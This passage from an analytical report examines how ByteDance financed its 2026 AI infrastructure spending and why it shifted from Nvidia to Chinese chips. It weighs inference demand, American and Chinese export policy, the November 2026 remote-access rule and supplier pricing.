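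The company therefore kept about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, down from 22 to 24 cents a year earlier. At the old rate, it would have earned $26 billion to $29 billion. The gap of $6 billion to $9 billion is a rough guide to how much AI costs reduced profit in the half-year, though other costs may have contributed.

Much of the effect of the 2026 purchases on ByteDance's profit will appear in later years, because a company normally spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. A chip that costs 50,000 yuan and lasts five years reduces profit by 10,000 yuan a year. Spending 200 billion yuan on equipment with the same lifetime would reduce annual profit by about $6 billion, and spending $70 billion would reduce it by $14 billion, although buildings last longer and would lower the second figure.

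ByteDance needs the cash sooner. It earned about $50 billion in 2025, and Bloomberg's sources said this profit would pay for much of the planned spending. It would more than cover a $30 billion budget but fall about $20 billion short of a $70 billion one.

By September, ByteDance was arranging to borrow more than that, about $29.6 billion. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that ByteDance first sought $20 billion and raised the amount after banks offered more. 丁 adds that offers exceeded $30 billion and that the interest rate, 0.68 percentage points above a standard American benchmark, was among the lowest for a Chinese technology company. If the benchmark were 4%, the interest would come to about $1.4 billion a year, under 3% of ByteDance's 2025 profit. The banks had not yet signed the agreement when 丁 wrote. The loan was for general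 purposes, so some of it may not be spent on AI. ByteDance had also agreed to sell its games company Moonton for $6 billion.

Other Chinese companies were under more financial pressure. The research firm Rhodium Group expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and found that income from their AI laboratories covered less than 8% of that spending. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were spending more cash than they took in, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). ByteDance's AI income looks no higher relative to its spending. If Volcano Engine earned its 15 billion yuan, that would cover 7.5% of a 200-billion-yuan budget, or about 3% of a $70 billion one.

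Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects a lack of money to hold Chinese AI back more than export controls will in the long run. ByteDance is a partial exception for now, because its advertising and shopping businesses pay for its models. In 2026 lenders offered it more than it first asked for, while Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

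## Was it inference load, export controls, policy or price that decided the choice?

Growing use of Doubao best explains why ByteDance needed so many more chips in 2026, but not why it chose Chinese ones. In 2025, while Doubao's traffic grew more than twelve-fold, ByteDance bought almost no Huawei chips and more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company. It turned to Chinese chips because the American and Chinese governments together kept most Nvidia chips out of its data centres in China. Price and availability mattered more when ByteDance chose among Chinese suppliers.

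Each of the four explanations implies a different buying pattern. If inference load drove ByteDance's choice, its purchases would rise with its traffic and favour chips suited to inference. If American export controls drove it, ByteDance would buy Chinese chips when Nvidia's supply stopped and return to Nvidia when supply resumed. If Chinese policy drove it, ByteDance would buy Chinese chips even when the US government allowed Nvidia to sell. If price drove it, ByteDance would make several suppliers compete and use Chinese chips wherever they were cheaper, including abroad.

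### Why did ByteDance need more chips?

The December 2025 report, relayed by TechNode, attributed ByteDance's planned Huawei order to both the end of H20 deliveries and the surge in token use. The loss of H20 supply mattered more because demand was growing. If Doubao's traffic had been flat, ByteDance could have kept using the chips it already had.

ByteDance raised its planned AI infrastructure budget by at least 25% between December 2025 and early May 2026, while daily token usage more than doubled. This gap is only weak evidence against inference load as a cause, because agents reuse many of their tokens, which take less compute to process, and companies order chips for expected rather than current traffic.

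The kinds of chip ByteDance sought also fit the load explanation, but they only weakly support it. Huawei designed the 950PR for inference, and Reuters' sources expected ByteDance to use most of the Iluvatar chips for inference too. However, Chinese chips are easier to use for inference than for pre-training, so a company that had to buy them for any reason would probably use them for inference first. ByteDance could also move Nvidia chips from inference to training and replace them with Chinese ones, in which case it would be ordering inference chips because it needed more training capacity.

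ByteDance bought so many Nvidia chips in 2025 partly because it worried that Washington would cut off the supply, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*.

### How two governments kept Nvidia out

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its weakened H20 chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the rule, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

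Washington soon relented and began issuing licences in July, according to Fortune (2025), with a plan to take 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's annual report says the licences came in August and led to about $60 million in H20 sales. That is less than 1% of what the company had expected to lose in a single quarter, so the licences did little to restore the trade.

Beijing had meanwhile begun to discourage purchases. Chinese regulators asked companies in August to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, The Standard reports. In September the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report.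 The Financial Times later removed a claim that the September instruction covered all of Nvidia's AI chips.

In November 2025 The Information reported, citing two ByteDance employees, that regulators had barred the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. If the report is right, this ban matters more for Doubao than the other bans. ByteDance could keep using its existing Nvidia machines, but it would need other hardware for any new data centre in China. Each further rise in traffic would therefore add to its demand for Chinese chips, even if its engineers preferred Nvidia's.

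Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* links the remark to Beijing blocking H20 sales that Washington had approved, so Huang was describing the effect of both governments' decisions.

Nvidia's revenue from direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong was $7.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. That total doesn't show how much ByteDance bought, and it can include graphics cards for games, chips for data centres abroad, and parts that Chinese server makers resell to foreign customers.

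### The H200

The same contest followed over the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. On 15 January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export it to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters had to show that American customers had enough chips, have a third party test the chips for export in the United States, and check who would use them remotely.

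Chinese customs blocked the H200 that month. Shortly afterwards, China approved about 400,000 of the chips in total for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. One of its sources said the companies still hadn't placed orders because the licences were too restrictive.

By May the US government had cleared ByteDance and several others to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no sales had followed. Quartz (2026) reports that the buyers backed away on instructions from Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Beijing wanted companies to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry". His department runs the American export controls, so he had a motive to blame China. The American terms were also unattractive, since the US government wanted 25% of the revenue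 and the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

ByteDance finally received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, half the number it had planned to buy, and Tencent received about as many. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), summarising another Financial Times report, says China's state planning agency approved orders one by one and told companies to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong. The article gives the American limit as 100,000 chips per company rather than 75,000.

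Hong Kong has little room for Nvidia's H200s. Its data centres have a capacity of about 581 megawatts. Each H200 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts, or 12% of that capacity, before any power for cooling or networks. Engineers in mainland China can use chips in Hong Kong remotely, so Beijing's approach gives companies some access to Nvidia chips while leaving demand on the mainland to Chinese suppliers.

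The reported shipments are consistent with Nvidia's revenue figures. At $20,000 each, 20,000 H200s would bring in $400 million. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that the chip's Chinese sales were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, which puts them below $890 million.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales of these chips in China |
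|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Blocked the H20 | No reported ban on the H20 | Stopped |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Licensed some H20s | Discouraged or blocked orders | About $60 million |
| February to May 2026 | Licensed limited numbers of H200s | Held up purchases | None |
| Summer 2026 | Continued to license H200s | Let ByteDance and Tencent receive about 10,000 each | Under $890 million |

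### Which government mattered more?

After August 2025, Chinese policy was a more immediate obstacle than American export controls, because the US government was willing to license at least some chips that Chinese companies then did not buy. The evidence about Chinese policy is weaker, however, because most accounts of the Chinese government's instructions come from unnamed people, while the American rules are public.

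American limits would have left ByteDance short of Nvidia chips even if Beijing had allowed every purchase. By the earlier estimate, the growth in Doubao's traffic between December and June would have required about 240,000 more H800s, including enough for peak hours. Even if each H200 did 1.5 times the work of an H800, 75,000 H200s would have covered less than half of that growth. ByteDance could not have made up the difference with newer Nvidia chips in China because Washington did not allow their sale there.

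The two governments' policies also influenced each other. Beijing had more reason to promote Chinese chips once Washington had shown it could stop deliveries at short notice. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, ByteDance turned to Chinese chips to reduce geopolitical risk and to meet Beijing's demands. A company that feared another sudden halt would want Chinese suppliers even without pressure from Beijing.

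Government encouragement had limited effect without restrictions on the alternatives. TimesLIVE's *ByteDance, Alibaba show keen interest in Huawei’s new AI chip, sources say* notes that private companies remained reluctant to buy the 910C despite an official campaign for domestic chips. ByteDance's plan to spend 40 billion yuan on Huawei chips became public in December 2025, eight months after the H20 halt but weeks after the reported ban on Nvidia in new data centres. The timing suggests the ban mattered, although ByteDance's large stock of Nvidia chips could also have delayed the effect of the halt.

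### What ByteDance did abroad, and what its rivals did

ByteDance leased Nvidia capacity in its data centres outside China, which it ran under different rules. If inference alone made Chinese chips the natural choice, ByteDance should have used them for its foreign customers too.

ByteDance's overseas leases of Nvidia chips also suggest that price wasn't the main reason. An H200 at $20,000 costs about 2.7 times as much as a 950PR at 50,000 yuan, but it has about twice the arithmetic speed and three times the memory bandwidth. Neither chip is clearly cheaper for answering users, and ByteDance already has software for Nvidia's chips. The leases are imperfect evidence because Huawei couldn't meet demand in China and had few chips to spare for other countries. But the leases and ByteDance's acceptance of H200s that were awkward to use suggest that it still wanted Nvidia chips when it could get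 them.

Alibaba and Tencent have different businesses from ByteDance but faced the same rules in China. Alibaba's Qwen app had well under half as many monthly users as Doubao. Yet all three companies ordered Huawei's 950PR in bulk and continued to seek Nvidia capacity. Tencent originally planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The rules that applied to all three explain their shared turn to Chinese chips better than anything particular to Doubao.

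This comparison can't rule out inference load as a shared cause, because all three companies were processing more tokens. The number of app users is also a poor measure of total traffic, since Alibaba's load is similar to Doubao's even though its app has fewer users.

Rising demand alone doesn't push companies towards Chinese chips. Demand for AI computing also grew quickly outside China, where it led to more orders for Nvidia. The company's data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing. The company assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its next forecast.

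### The American rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could get around many American limits by using Nvidia chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had required licences since November 2023 for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing a broader rule that had absorbed this requirement, which made it unclear whether it still enforced the requirement itself. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the following year as an opening for such sales and notes that nobody knows how many chips were sold in that time.

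On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the licence requirement still applied, but let data centres keep using chips they already had. Reuters reported on the Iluvatar talks two weeks later, but the guidance probably didn't cause them, because it concerned chips outside China and the talks were mainly about inference for Doubao. The talks had also presumably begun before Reuters reported them.

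Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners after May. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the limits on physical shipments.

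The threshold is low for a company of ByteDance's size. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 doing 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores about 16,000, so 750 of them would reach the limit. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. The tens of thousands of newer chips ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would exceed the limit many times over.

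Data centres that were already supplying more than this to Chinese companies have a 90-day period, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they risk losing future access to American chips. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The Decoder reports that ByteDance has a $25 billion project in Thailand. ByteDance's planned data centre in Finland is outside the five countries, but the limit on supplying Chinese companies applies there too.

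### Why the 2027 budgets changed

On 2 December Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Tencent was considering moving as much as half. The sources gave no amount for ByteDance, and all three companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

This is the clearest case of export controls causing a shift. Within two weeks of the rule, the companies began to revise their existing plans, and there is no sign that a change in traffic explains this. The controls affected training as well as inference. Reuters describes rented capacity abroad as a crucial way for Chinese developers to train advanced models. The start-up Z.AI had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, and Moonshot warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead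 of six months.

Some of the Chinese chips ByteDance uses in 2027 may therefore replace Nvidia chips it would have used for training. ByteDance could train on the Chinese chips if they prove good enough, or use them for inference and keep its remaining Nvidia chips for training. Its overseas data centres also served customers, so part of the money it moves will still pay for inference. The reports don't give enough detail to estimate the split between training and inference.

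A larger budget for Chinese chips doesn't guarantee a larger supply. If Tencent moved 15 billion yuan to Huawei's 950PR at 60,000 yuan per chip, it would be trying to buy 250,000 chips, a third of the number Huawei planned to ship in 2026. The November rule made supply harder to expand by also restricting foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Chinese chipmakers could gain a larger share of that investment while their customers end up with less computing power than they had planned.

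### Why these suppliers?

Restrictions on Nvidia chips explain why ByteDance looked to Chinese companies, but not why it chose Huawei, Cambricon or Iluvatar. Huawei was the obvious main supplier because it planned to make far more chips than its Chinese rivals. It also helped that Huawei's 950PR was focused on inference and worked better with existing software.

The three big buyers differ most in their other suppliers. For 2027, Tencent may spend more on Enflame, which it backs, and Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance also plans to spend more on its own chips, but the first ones disappointed it in 2026, so it had more reason than Alibaba to look for another outside supplier. That could explain its interest in Iluvatar and Kunlunxin better than either government's rules, since buying more from Huawei would have satisfied Beijing just as well.

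ByteDance may also have wanted more suppliers so that it could bargain. The favourable price that Iluvatar reportedly offered supports this, but the overall market favoured sellers. The 950PR's price rise in the spring suggests that Huawei's customers did not have strong bargaining power. Iluvatar was probably an exception because it was small and had much to gain from supplying ByteDance.

Availability is a simpler explanation for ByteDance seeking a third supplier. In May, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected Chinese AI chips to become available in large quantities in the second half of the year, according to Business Recorder. ByteDance was negotiating for delivery in 2026, when Chinese production was due to increase, and Huawei had more orders than it could fill. A company in that position would have had good reason to order from several chipmakers even if it didn't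 care about price.
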